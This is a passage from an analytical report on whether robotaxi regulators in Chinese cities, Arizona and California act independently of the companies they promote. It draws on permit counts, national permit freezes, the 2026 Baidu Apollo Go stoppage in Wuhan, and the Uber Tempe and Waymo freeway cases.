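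The timing of Wuhan's investments is weak evidence that they affected its investigation of Baidu. The city's development zone signed its 1 billion yuan fund two months before Baidu's cars stopped in the streets, and began its new park five months after they stopped, when Baidu had still not made the cause public. The dates could suggest that the city went on promoting the industry while its investigation drifted. But a project of that size takes a long time to plan, and the park's tenants will make cockpit materials and trim, whatever was wrong with Baidu's cars. Finding out whether the zone's plans affected the investigation would require knowing whether the transport bureau asked Baidu for data it didn't get, who approved the restart, and whether anyone from the zone was present when it was approved.

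## What permit records show

If a city's stake in a company affects how officials judge that company, the effect should appear in the permits they grant. Cities announce how many vehicles they have licensed, and sometimes which company received a permit and on what terms. Beijing's figures go back to 2018, when a short table could list every company.

### Beijing's counts

In 2018 Beijing gave eight companies permits for 56 cars, 45 of them Baidu's. According to the Beijing economy bureau's report for that year, Baidu's cars drove about 140,000 of the 154,000 test kilometres, or 91%. Audi drove its one car 81 kilometres, and the ride-hailing company DiDi drove its two cars a combined 78 kilometres. Some companies hardly used their permits on the road, but they did use them for publicity. That October all eight showed their cars at a world conference on connected vehicles, which the Beijing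 government hosted with the national industry ministry.

The officials who granted the permits were also helping companies to qualify. The joint working group met 15 times that year and dealt with funding as well as licences. In August the economy bureau and a local innovation centre offered small and medium-sized Beijing companies 20 free assessments of their cars' driving ability and 2,500 hours of discounted practice time. Subsidising assessments does not in itself lower the standard, and the extra practice probably made the cars safer, but the bureau now had a reason to want the companies it had sponsored to pass.

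In 2019, 73 cars from 12 companies took part in tests in Beijing, including 52 of Baidu's, according to *Baidu Led in Self-Driving Tests in Beijing Last Year* (Zhang, 2020). Baidu ran 55 cars in 2020, three quarters of those tested that year (CnTechPost, 2021). *Report lays out figures on Beijing's self-driving vehicle tests* (Zhang, 2021) gave a running total of 87 cars from 14 companies. By May 2021 the total was 99 cars from 15 companies, according to *Beijing's Self-Driving Vehicle Test Mileage Tops 3 Mln Km* (Xinhua, 2021).

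Later counts are much higher. *Beijing's Exploration in the Autonomous Driving Industry Development*, an undated set of slides from the office that runs the Beijing High-level Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone, reports 811 vehicles from 28 companies. Marketplace (2024) put the city's fleet at nearly 900 in November 2024. In July 2026 Su Guobin, a deputy head of the economy bureau, announced that Beijing had issued more than 1,500 test licences in total (Chen, 2026, *Level 2 Share of New Cars in Beijing Reaches 77.5%*).

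| Date | Companies | Total so far | Baidu's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 8 | 56 cars | 45 cars | Beijing economy bureau |
| End of 2019 | 13 | 77 cars | 52 of the 73 cars tested in 2019 | Monika (2020), Zhang (2020) |
| End of 2020 | 14 | 87 cars | 55 of the 73 cars tested in 2020 | Zhang (2021), CnTechPost |
| May 2021 | 15 | 99 cars | – | Xinhua |
| Undated | 28 | 811 vehicles | – | Demonstration zone |
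| November 2024 | – | Nearly 900 vehicles | – | Marketplace |
| July 2026 | – | Over 1,500 licences | – | Chen |

In the early years Beijing depended heavily on Baidu, which drove 754,000 of the city's 886,600 test kilometres in 2019. If officials had suspended Baidu for a year, test mileage would have fallen by about 85%, and Beijing could hardly have kept presenting itself as the national leader in testing. Baidu could have dominated without favouritism. It probably just applied to test more cars than anyone else, and the city also licensed Daimler, Audi and the Shanghai carmaker NIO.

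The newer official figures make this dependence harder to track. The demonstration zone's slides sort vehicles by type rather than by company, and Su gave only a total, so these figures don't show whether Baidu's share of Beijing's permits has fallen much since 2020.

### What a licence count measures

The growth from 56 to 1,500 also includes different kinds of vehicles. Of the 811 vehicles in the slides, 442 were passenger vehicles and 340 were small delivery or retail vehicles, which pose a different risk from taxis. Only 85 had no safety driver, and these matter most for robotaxi oversight.

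The number of licences also differs from the number of vehicles. When Wuhan's test zone issued its 1,000th licence in September 2023, only a little over 340 vehicles were routinely testing or operating there. Some cars had presumably received several licences, perhaps one for each stage or renewal, and others may have left the road. In Hong Kong, by contrast, one licence can cover a whole fleet, and by Lam's figures seven licences covered 63 vehicles. Ranking the two cities by licences would therefore reflect how they issue licences more than how many vehicles are on their roads.

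The national total has the same problem. Chen's companion article, *Over 20,000 Test and Demonstration Licences Issued Nationwide* (2026), quotes an industry ministry official on national licence numbers and test distances. Beijing had issued about 7.5% of the licences, but its vehicles accounted for about 65 million of the 220 million test kilometres, or 30%. Beijing's cars may drive more than those elsewhere, and other cities may issue licences more freely or count every renewal.

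Most of these totals are cumulative, so they don't fall when permits expire or are withdrawn. Beijing's 2018 report is more useful because it lists valid permits separately, and 54 of the 56 were still valid. NIO had lost one of its two, and BAIC, a Beijing carmaker, had lost its only one after 235 kilometres. The report gives no reason, but the permits may have expired, or been surrendered or withdrawn.

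Cities can also expand testing without issuing new permits, by opening more roads to the cars they have already licensed. Shanghai had 2,008 kilometres of test roads at the end of 2024, according to the Shanghai working group that promotes testing. A year later it had 5,239 kilometres, covering about a third of the city's area, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). A permit count would not show this 2.6-fold increase in the road open to each car.

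### A licence from the promoter's own office

The demonstration zone's own office issued Beijing's first permits for driverless ride-hailing. Butcher (2022) reported in *Baidu secures permits for autonomous ride-hailing operations in Beijing* that the office let Baidu carry passengers in 10 cars with nobody behind the wheel, within a 60-square-kilometre area. Baidu called the permits the first of their kind in China. Wuhan went further a few months later, when it approved a fully driverless commercial service.

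The permits had cautious terms, since 10 cars in a limited area are easy to watch. The problem is that they came from a zone that exists to develop self-driving in the city, and its office uses the slides to advertise that work. The office reports 2 million robotaxi orders, promises to extend the zone from 160 to 600 square kilometres, and closes with an invitation to share the opportunities of industrial reform. It also proposes a "Traffic Management Bureau" for self-driving vehicles, which would monitor them with cameras and a cloud platform. The monitoring might well be good, but if it showed that the expansion should wait, the people in charge of it would have to tell their own managers so.

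Baidu already planned to add 30 more cars when it announced the first 10. It may have been optimistic, or it may have had reason to expect approval. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing when it applied for the extra cars and what the office asked for in return.

### Permits that suit the city

Baidu received Wuhan's 1,000th test licence on 5 September 2023, at an industry forum in the city's development zone. At the same event, Baidu and the zone established a regional headquarters for Baidu's national self-driving platform, which the two were to create jointly, according to China Daily's *New regional headquarters established in Auto Valley* (2023).

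Baidu is unlikely to have been next in line by chance that day. Wuhan had granted about five permits a week since issuing its first four years earlier, so officials needed to hold one back for only a few days to have it ready for the ceremony. Such a delay does no harm. It would be more worrying if officials hurried a permit to meet a date, and the ceremony would look the same in either case. The event does show that the zone celebrated a safety authorisation with the company that received it.

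Shanghai did something similar on a larger scale. It issued its first eight demonstration-operation permits on 26 July 2025, during the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). The recipients included Baidu, its rival Pony.ai and the local taxi company Jin Jiang. These permits let companies charge fares, so they matter more than test licences. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the permits followed millions of kilometres of driving, which suggests that the companies were ready. But the conference date was fixed, so if one company had needed another month of checks, officials would have had to leave it out. Nobody has published a list of companies that were left out.

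The case of BAIC looks more suspicious at first. On 23 December 2025 Beijing gave licence plates to three Level 3 cars made by BAIC, a local carmaker. The city government described them as the first such plates in the country (*Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025). Su, whose bureau manages the city's road tests, later listed the car among the achievements of Beijing's car industry.

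Two facts weaken the suspicion that Beijing only wanted publicity. First, national ministries had a large part in the choice. In November 2023, four of them announced that they would select Level 3 and Level 4 models for a pilot scheme, with a safety officer in the driver's seat, according to a note by the law firm Han Kun (2023). Beijing's plates followed from that scheme. Second, the conditions were stricter than publicity alone would have required. The cars may drive themselves at up to 80 kilometres an hour, in a single lane, on named stretches of three expressways, and the system switches off everywhere else.

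The conditions on Level 3 tests have since loosened. Yicai's *Stelato G9 Wins Level 3 Road Test Licence in Beijing* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Stelato G9 became the first model licensed to test Level 3 driving in Beijing at 120 kilometres an hour. The licence covers testing but not sale, so the two limits aren't directly comparable.

In October 2026 Guangzhou let Xpeng run its robotaxi trial citywide. Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*, describes the city as the base for the robotaxi's development and production. That gives Guangzhou more to gain from Xpeng's success than from an outsider's. China Economic Review reported that in the same week Hefei gave a Level 3 test licence to a joint venture of Volkswagen and the Chinese carmaker JAC, which was already collecting road data there.

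Local companies would often get permits first even under a fair regulator, because their engineers live nearby and their cars have driven the local roads for longer. Guangzhou hasn't reserved its streets for local companies either, since Baidu was running robotaxis there by 2022. A fairer test would compare how long local and outside companies with similar driving records waited between a test permit and permission to charge fares. This comparison isn't possible yet because cities announce when they grant a permit but rarely when the company applied.

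### The missing refusals

Beijing's 2018 report and Shanghai's report for 2024 are the fullest official accounts here, and neither mentions an application that officials refused. Shanghai's working group counts 847 licensed vehicles from 38 companies, but it doesn't list the companies and reports no withdrawals.

This could mean that nobody was refused, but under Beijing's older test rules, a weak application could end with the authorised third party, before the joint group met to decide on it. An engineer might tell the company that its car wasn't ready, or the car might fail on the closed track, and the company would try again later without any official having to record a refusal.

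Suppose two cities each report 40 permits and no refusals. In the first, 40 companies applied and officials approved them all. In the second, 100 companies asked and officials informally told 60 of them to come back later. The second city is much stricter, but its published record is identical. The record also doesn't show why the city sent the 60 away. It may have done so because their cars were unsafe, or because they came from other cities and it wanted to protect its own companies.

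Much of the news about permits also comes from the companies. Baidu, Momenta, Xpeng and Volkswagen all announced their own permits. Because companies have reason to publicise approvals but not refusals, a news search would find very few refusals even if they were common.

Conditions are easier to find, because a company that announces a permit usually has to explain what it covers. Baidu's permit, for example, covered 10 cars and 60 square kilometres, and BAIC's set a speed limit. Such limits are one sign of independent oversight, but the company may have proposed them itself. Xpeng, for example, chose to admit its first passengers by invitation code. A limit is better evidence of independence if the company asked for more and officials refused, but the announcements omit whether this happened.

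Withdrawals should be easier to trace, at least in Beijing, where the 2020 rules required the joint group to announce any approval it withdrew. If it announced none while those rules applied, either every company behaved well enough to keep its permit or the group did not follow its own rule. The third party's spot checks might show which explanation is right, if they were published.

### Two freezes

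China has stopped issuing new robotaxi permits at least twice, and the reasons were quite different.

Regulators first froze approvals in late 2024, after Baidu expanded across nearly all of Wuhan in June. Baidu had only about 400 robotaxis there, compared with an average of 29,400 ride-hailing cars working each day (Zhai, 2025, *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?*). Residents still feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and some protested. Bloomberg reported that the freeze lasted several months and that regulators imposed it to calm the public.

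It is unclear when this freeze began or who ordered it. Zhai describes a "policy cooling-off period" of almost six months that was ending in late December 2024, which would put its start around July. Bloomberg reports that permits resumed only in early 2025, although IM Motors, a subsidiary of the Shanghai carmaker SAIC, announced a Level 4 test licence on 30 December. Bloomberg refers only to "regulators". The ministries may have told cities to stop, or nervous city governments may have slowed down on their own. If cities did it themselves, this would be the best example of promoters restraining an industry they wanted to grow. But they would have been responding to anger about jobs, so the freeze would be weak evidence of how they treat a dangerous car.

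City legislators helped end that freeze. Wuhan's new regulations won provincial approval, and Beijing passed its own, within two days at the end of December. One person in the industry told Zhai that local laws would clarify the path to commercial service.

The second freeze was about safety, and its source is clearer. After more than 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan's streets, the industry ministry and two other national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis in April 2026. They told local governments to carry out full self-reviews and monitor the cars more closely, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Fortune (2026) described the same restrictions. An industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi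 licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Star.

Unlike a freeze by one city, a national freeze keeps cities from gaining business by being lenient. If Wuhan alone had stopped issuing permits, Baidu could have put its next cars in a more lenient city, and Wuhan would have lost that business. But the national freeze also kept Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, although their cars had not stopped.

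The freeze also applied only to new permits, so Pony AI and WeRide kept their services running. The ministries asked local governments to review themselves, so departments with growth targets checked their own work. The industry ministry also has a conflict of interest. In July its official Guo Shougang cited the 20,000 licences as evidence of the industry's progress and announced that the ministry would speed up a five-year plan for the industry. But the ministry had stopped new permits three months earlier, so a body that promotes an industry can evidently restrain it, at least after a very public failure.

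Shenzhen loosened its rules while the freeze was in force. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reported that the city passed the first major revision of its self-driving law on 25 May, and The Star adds that the city lowered barriers to entry. The timing may be a coincidence, since a revision like this takes months to prepare. Shenzhen was also tightening its supervision. Three days after the vote, Yicai reported that the city was connecting to companies' data in real time and improving how it handled accidents. Still, Shenzhen went ahead with the vote just after the ministries had asked cities for caution.

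One of the first permits after the freeze went to Momenta, a developer of self-driving software, which announced on 21 July that it could test its robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reported that the authorities were allowing only tests for now, with no commercial service without human supervision, and that each city had to make its own safety assessment before approving new tests. Three months later Guangzhou allowed Xpeng to charge fares. So the ministries set the limits, and the cities again judged whether a particular company was safe.

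Baidu's existing service in Wuhan also stopped, but it isn't clear who decided to stop it. On 1 April Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended orders throughout the city, according to the news site ifeng. Bloomberg reported only that operations "have also been suspended" while local authorities investigated. Wuhan passed one of the tests of independence only if its transport bureau ordered the halt, because the city would then have suspended a service that it had promised to expand.

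Baidu's gradual restart was sensible, but here too the public doesn't know whether the transport bureau required it or Baidu chose it. Residents saw the company's cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August passengers could book them in three districts, including the development zone where the driverless service had begun. Before the stoppage the service had covered nearly the whole city.

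### San Francisco's objections

San Francisco's officials could only object to California's robotaxi permits, as they did before the state expanded paid services in August 2023. That October, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (about six metres), according to Fortune's Chinese edition. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month.

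The crash doesn't prove the city's officials were right in August, since a car can injure someone in a way nobody warned about. But although San Francisco had no vote, its objections were on record before anything went wrong. A Chinese traffic police officer with similar doubts would raise them inside the joint working group. That officer might have far more influence than San Francisco had, and might even stop the permit. If the doubts failed to persuade the group, though, the public would probably never hear of them.

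In California's suspension, the department withdrew permits it had itself granted to a named company and told the public, even though the state is home to much of the self-driving industry. Comparable action is hard to find in the Chinese records. In both countries the clearest stop came from above the city level, from a state department in California and national ministries in China. This gives some support for keeping the power to suspend away from the city hall that courted the company.

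The suspension hurt Cruise, but it was probably only part of the reason General Motors stopped funding the company in December 2024. Zhai attributes the exit to the huge investment the business needed. Robotaxi companies run their cars as fleets, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes of Waymo, so one suspension can take a whole company off the road. A city that has spent years attracting such a company would find suspending it much harder than a state agency would.

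In their comparison of San Francisco and Wuhan for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference in growth mainly to government policy. If they are right, a large number of permits mostly reflects how much a government wants robotaxis, so a city's permit total is poor evidence that they are safe.

The paper's choice of companies limits the comparison. It leaves out Cruise, so Waymo, which kept its permits, represents San Francisco. The paper also came out in October 2025, five months before Baidu's cars stopped. The service then took no bookings in Wuhan for about four months.

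## What incident reports show

When a licensed service fails in public, officials have to decide within hours whether to stop it, and later how much to tell people about the cause. Wuhan's officials faced both decisions after Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the city's main roads on 31 March 2026. Eight months later, the public still knows very little about why the cars stopped, though it knows a good deal about what passengers experienced that night.

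### The night of 31 March

Wuhan's police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin. Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road and would not move, some on elevated roads and others on the city's ring roads. Police and transport officials went out with Apollo Go's staff to deal with them.

For some passengers this was only a nuisance. One told *Red Star News*, in an account that FintecDaily repeats, that the car had stuttered as it set off, then turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a request to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a notice that staff would come in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. The door opened normally.

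A man surnamed Lu was in more danger. His car stopped on the Third Ring Road with trucks rushing past on both sides, and at about 10:40 p.m. he said he had been inside it for nearly two hours, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. In a video he supplied, the system hangs up each time he calls the number on the rear-seat screen. The news site ifeng reported that a passenger, apparently the same man, called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

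Baidu's cars seem to have used stopping in place as the safe state that Level 4 requires. That was reasonable on a side street, but on a ring road it left people in a live traffic lane, with a help line that couldn't handle so many calls at once.

The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. A traffic police officer put it at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), while a later commentary on ifeng estimated 80 to 100. If Baidu had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, as Caixin reported in a digest of its own story, about one in ten stopped. An investigator would want to know what those cars had in common, such as a software version, a part of the city or a server.

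The police notice, issued early the next morning, reported no injuries, but there were collisions. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang Zhen describes online videos of vehicles running into the back of others, and the ifeng commentary also mentions several such crashes. The drivers' insurers probably know how many there were, but nobody seems to have published a count.

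### Promises and self-reviews

The police blamed a suspected system failure and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, staff at Wuhan's transport bureau told the press that departments had started looking for the root cause and were pressing Baidu to correct its faults. They promised an official notice covering the findings and corrections. This was a good promise, but it was easier to drop than a written commitment because unnamed staff made it in an interview, apparently without giving a date.

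The transport bureau was a better choice of investigator than an industry department because it has to keep traffic moving. But it still answers to the city government that signed the 2023 agreement with Baidu. A finding that the city had let the fleet grow too fast would embarrass the bureau's superiors, and perhaps the bureau itself.

On 14 April three national ministries told local governments to inspect themselves. According to Internet Info Agency, the offices that met were an equipment department of the industry ministry, the traffic bureau of the public security ministry, and the transport ministry's department for transport services. They wanted local authorities to identify their main problems, correct them, and improve their procedures and policies. *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), the English summary on the Hunan provincial government's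 website, adds a call for better emergency response, which passengers in Wuhan had needed.

That summary refers only to "recent safety events" and does not mention Wuhan or Baidu. Journalists made the connection, as in Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). The summary also does not include an instruction to publish the results.

Self-reviews can catch some problems, because a city's own staff are the people most likely to know that nobody reads a certain monthly report or that a company has too few rescue crews at night. They are much less likely to conclude that they should have refused an expansion. In Wuhan, candid reviewers would have to ask why the city let driverless cars onto ring roads before anyone had tested what would happen if a hundred of them stopped together, and the officials best placed to answer would be those who approved the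 expansion.

Some cities did act. The Bamboo Works, a business news site, reported that Apollo Go was running safety drills and inspecting its vehicles in Dongguan, Guangdong, before a gradual return. The same article describes one broken robotaxi as a product problem, but says a hundred stopped in traffic begin to look like an infrastructure problem. Inspectors who test cars one at a time could miss the infrastructure problem.

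Four national regulators started a one-year safety campaign that examines carmakers' research, production and products, according to AutoTechInsight's *China launches one-year intelligent connected vehicle safety inspection campaign*. The campaign doesn't appear to cover the local departments that license the carmakers.

### A quiet return

Apollo Go also stopped running in cities where its cars had caused no trouble on 31 March. By late June it was back in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou or Jiaxing (Wang Tiemei, 2026, *60 Days After the Breakdown, Wuhan Calls for Apollo Go*). The returning cars had new paintwork and a safety card showing passengers where to find the emergency pull and the escape hammer.

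In Wuhan the app still listed the city as open. People could choose pickup and drop-off points and request a car, but the app then showed that none was available. Residents found rows of covered robotaxis in a car park. Many people wanted the service back, partly because a ten-kilometre trip cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi. Some drivers told Wang that traffic flowed better without the robotaxis. A passenger who had been stuck for a long time in a stopped car on an elevated road had received a half-price coupon as compensation.

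When riders could book again in August, people in the development zone got cars and completed their trips, but in Caidian district the app accepted orders and no car came. Both areas are outlying and have less traffic than the centre, so starting there was a sensible precaution, whoever decided on it.

On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app, one of the few visible changes after the stoppage. According to FintecDaily, the new terms describe the technology as still in testing and list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. It's unclear how far a court would enforce this. The terms don't apply to other drivers who might run into a stopped robotaxi, since they never ordered a ride.

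The service's status was less clear by November. Baidu's third-quarter results, published on 16 November, did not mention Wuhan in the section on robotaxis. At about that time, local officials told residents that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return to trial commercial service. Huxiu's *Can Wuhan's Robotaxi Model Go Nationwide?* (2026) reports this reply and also that some areas had gradually resumed operations.

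The two statements are hard to reconcile. Under Shanghai's rules, a service at the road-test stage could not sell rides. Wuhan may use the term more loosely, the August service may have been a trial that has since shrunk, or the city may have moved Apollo Go back to an earlier permit stage. Moving it back would limit a company the city had courted and would be evidence of independent oversight, but Wuhan would have to announce the decision before the public could credit the city for it.

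As of late November, neither the transport bureau nor Baidu seems to have published an explanation of the stoppage. On 26 August, a news outlet sent Baidu's robotaxi service questions about its corrections, and it had received no reply when it published its article.

### Why the cause matters

Sources have given several explanations for why the cars stopped. Apollo Go's agent told the passenger on the side street that there was a network fault. The police called it a system failure. The July commentary on ifeng says, without citing a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop. An industry insider told the news site *The Paper* that an unexpected event had probably set off the cars' safety self-check.

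These could all describe one event. If the cars lost their connection, a self-check might have noticed and stopped them, and a police officer might reasonably call the result a system failure. But the remedy depends on why the connection failed. If Baidu's servers had crashed, it could add backups. If a telecoms network had gone down, other robotaxi companies, such as Pony AI and WeRide, might face the same risk and would want to know. A faulty software update would call for a different rule, such as requiring companies to update a few cars first.

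The new national safety standard deals with one of these possibilities. Wang Tiemei explains that, under the version drafters completed on 16 June, a self-driving system may receive remote assistance but should not depend on it to drive. If communication becomes unreliable, the car must respond using its own equipment, for instance by making a safe stop. Wang takes this to include slowing down and pulling over. That would have helped Lu considerably if a lost connection was the cause, but if the cause was something else, Wuhan's cars could meet the standard and still stop in the road.

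San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, which Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) describes as less dramatic. A power cut put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped where they were. The trigger was obvious to anyone in the area, so regulators and residents could immediately ask how the cars should behave when the lights fail. Regulators and residents in Wuhan first need Baidu or the city to tell them what happened.

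### Earlier incidents in Wuhan and Zhuzhou

Wuhan had some warning of problems with Apollo Go's cars. In July 2024 one of them had a minor collision with a pedestrian who, according to FintecDaily, was crossing against a red light. Several of the company's cars also stalled in the street that month and caused a traffic jam. In August a mapping fault led to a pause in operations.

The collision received the most attention but may be the least informative of the three incidents. A pedestrian who steps out on red can surprise any driver, and the slight knock suggests that the car was moving slowly. The stalled cars look more important now. If they stopped for the same reason as the hundred or so cars in 2026, Baidu and the city had 20 months' notice of the fault. Outsiders can't check this because no official account of either the stall or the mapping fault seems to have appeared. The police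 probably decided who was responsible for the collision, as they do for ordinary accidents, without publishing anything about the car's software.

A more serious case occurred in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan, where the transport company Hello began a trial robotaxi service in August 2025. In November one of its cars was in a collision and did not stop immediately. In December a car trapped a pedestrian underneath it, and the service stopped. Staff on the city's public hotline later told callers that it was suspended and that nobody had decided when it would resume.

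The weeks between the two accidents most need explaining. Continuing to drive after a collision is a dangerous fault in any car, as the Cruise accident in San Francisco had shown two years earlier. Either officials knew about the November collision and let the service continue, or they didn't know because the reporting system had failed. A published investigation could show which, but the accounts of the case mention no investigator or report. They also don't make clear whether Hello or the city stopped the service.

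### Arizona and the death in Tempe

Arizona had courted a self-driving company too. In December 2016 California withdrew the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because Uber had refused to apply for test permits. Arizona required no special permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

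Eight days later Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona. So a promoter can act against a company it has recruited, at least after a death that made headlines around the world. The state gave up little by suspending the tests, because Uber had already stopped them voluntarily. Uber closed its Arizona test operation that May.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. This federal agency examines accidents and makes recommendations, but it neither licenses nor promotes the companies involved. It issued a preliminary report after about two months and its conclusions in November 2019. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee in the car had been looking at a phone.

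The board found that the employee's inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. It recommended that the state require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and have experts assess the applications. The board cannot impose rules, so Arizona was free to ignore this advice. But Arizona had promoted itself on its light regulation, and it now had to answer a public, technical account of how that approach had contributed to a death.

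The final report took 20 months, so Wuhan's silence after eight months doesn't prove that officials are suppressing anything. The preliminary report is a better comparison because it gave the public the basic facts during the investigation, and Wuhan has had time to publish several like it.

The county prosecutor where the crash happened also had a conflict of interest, because the office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. The office passed the question of Uber's criminal liability to another county, whose prosecutor found no basis for charges against the company. The transfer may not have left Uber any worse off, but it meant that someone with no connection to the company made the decision. The six sets of Chinese city rules do not require the departments that supervise robotaxis to have that independence.

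### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order restricts Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The department gave its reasons by email. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. A day later, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and a driver's video spread widely. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Highway 101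 events caused no injuries or collisions.

The case is a useful comparison with Wuhan, where the police also reported no injuries. California acted within a week on the risk that the cars would hit a construction worker. The department told Waymo that the ban will stay until the company provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

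Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May 2026. The company stopped its freeway rides, filed a recall with the federal road safety agency for the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July. The department imposed a restriction and required corrections at the time, but the cars repeated the mistake within about three months after the rides resumed. So an authority that is willing to restrict a company can still misjudge when it is safe for the company to resume service.

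Publicity also depended partly on luck. The order took effect on 11 November, and the public learned of it on the 17th, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. The department confirmed its reasons the same day. Those reasons describe what the cars did but not why the software did it, so even this disclosure is fairly limited compared with the board's report on Tempe.

A partial ban is much easier to impose than a complete one. Waymo still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets. The order covered only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Wuhan could have imposed a partial ban at any time before March 2026 by keeping driverless cars off its ring roads until Baidu showed that it could get passengers out of the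 cars quickly.

### The five signs, case by case

The table below applies the five signs of oversight independence to each case. "Unknown" means neither the authority nor the company seems to have made the answer public.

| Case | Did officials refuse or limit a permit? | Did they suspend without an order from above? | Did someone outside the promoting body investigate? | Did anyone publish the cause? | Did someone other than the promoter decide on the restart? |
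|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, collision and stalled cars, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown who ordered the August pause | Unknown | No official account | Unknown |
| Zhuzhou, two accidents, 2025 | Unknown | Service suspended, unknown by whom | Unknown | No official account | No restart date given |
| Wuhan, mass stoppage, 2026 | Possibly, if the return to road tests was the city's decision | Unknown whether the city or Baidu decided | Partly: the police and the transport bureau, under the same city government | No, despite the promise | Unknown |
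| Tempe, fatal crash, 2018 | No, Arizona required no special permit | Yes, the governor did, after Uber had stopped | Yes, a federal board | Yes, in detail | Did not arise, since Uber closed its Arizona operation |
| California, Waymo, 2026 | Yes, no freeways | Yes | Yes, the state licensing department | Partly: reasons for the ban, but no technical cause | Yes, the same department |

An "unknown" is not necessarily a failure. Wuhan's transport bureau may have ordered the suspension, demanded all of Baidu's data and refused several requests to restart. If it did, it acted much as California's department did, but the city lost the credit by not publishing its findings. In that case, publishing them would also have shown residents that the city protects them from a company it promotes.

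The "no official account" entries are stronger evidence against the cities. An official notice is meant to inform the public, so one that nobody can find has mostly failed, whatever officials did in private.

Arizona had the weakest permit system of the five cases before the crash, but it did fairly well afterward, mainly because a federal board investigated and published the best report of the five. A state or city can therefore learn from its mistakes even with a promoter in charge of testing, if an outside body has access to the data and a duty to publish. But the report came too late to help Herzberg, and a permit system might have required Uber to deal with inattentive operators before the crash.

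The comparison favours the United States more than it should, because the table omits American incidents that nobody investigated or reported, just as it omits Chinese ones. Tempe is famous partly because it was investigated so thoroughly, and the Waymo ban became public because a reporter found out about it.

### Safer cars or fewer reports

On 18 November 2026 Robin Li, who leads Baidu, said Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC...* (2026). He presumably meant that its cars have about a tenth as many accidents over the same distance. This may be true, since robotaxis don't get drunk or tired and they obey speed limits.

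A company's count of robotaxi accidents and the police's count of accidents by human drivers can leave out different accidents. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers cause 100 injuries and robotaxis cause 50. The police record 80 of the 100, because some people settle privately. The company counts 8 of the 50, because it leaves out minor injuries and any accident it blames on the other party. The published figures would be 80 and 8, so robotaxis would look ten times as safe when they were really twice as safe.

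Incident reports can also make robotaxis look too dangerous. A robotaxi's cameras record even minor scrapes, while a human driver who clips a bollard usually tells nobody. If a city made robotaxi companies report every contact, their cars could look worse than human drivers while causing less harm. A fair comparison needs the same definition of an accident and the same kinds of road for both.

The police reported no injuries from the stoppage in Wuhan, but it blocked main roads, left passengers in live traffic and led to collisions. An official who judged the service by injuries alone would have seen nothing wrong on 1 April. Counting hours of blocked road or failed calls for help would have shown the problem.

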